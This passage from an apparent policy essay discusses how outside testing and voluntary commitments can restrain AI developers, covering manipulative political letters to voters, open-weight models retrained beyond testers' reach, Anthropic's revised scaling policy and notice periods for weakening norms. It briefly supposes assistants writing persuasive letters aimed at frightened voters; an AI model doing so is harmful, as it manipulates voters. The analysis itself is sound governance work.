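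But exposure doesn't always hurt a company. A published test showing that an assistant writes persuasive letters to frightened voters could attract campaign consultants. The test deters the company only if other customers, employees or regulators care about the result. A consultation could help by showing those other customers that most people object to such letters. It would also give testers a common norm to test against, so that each developer couldn't define manipulation in its own favour.

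Testing has gaps too. Testers can try the public version of an assistant, but not necessarily a version a developer has customised for a political party. Some developers also release *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and modify. A campaign could retrain one to write whatever letters it likes, and the developer and testers might never find out.

How much it matters that some developers don't adopt a norm depends on the norm. If five of six assistants refuse to write targeted letters, a campaign can use the sixth, so voters may get little protection. But most users benefit if five of six assistants tell users that they are machines. Developers who want to begin without universal agreement would therefore do better to start with disclosure than with a ban on targeted letters. Stopping the letters would require almost every capable model to refuse to write them, or a law that punishes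 the campaigns that send them.

### How long does a voluntary commitment last?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company plans to manage risks from its more capable models, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

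The change fits Landemore and Tang's view that companies hesitate to hold back when they can't rely on their rivals. But it shows a weakness in their plan, because the promise to admit evaluators is voluntary too. A company under pressure could withdraw evaluators' access just as Anthropic withdrew its pledge.

Anthropic isn't unusual in this. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reports that nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition increased. Some changes may have been sensible, since a company shouldn't keep a threshold that better evidence shows no longer measures danger. Publishing the evidence for each change would help outsiders tell whether the company was correcting a threshold or giving in to competition.

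Existing law can make companies' promises somewhat stronger. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer could face a legal challenge if it advertised that its assistant never wrote targeted political letters while knowingly selling that service to campaigns. But the law usually gives little protection against a company that openly changes its policy before changing its product.

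Developers could therefore commit to following a norm and to waiting before they weaken it. A developer might promise to keep its rule on targeted letters for two years and give six months' notice before weakening it. It could put the same terms in its contracts with public buyers, who could then claim compensation if it broke them. The notice would give election officials time to warn voters and rival developers time to decide whether to keep their own rules.
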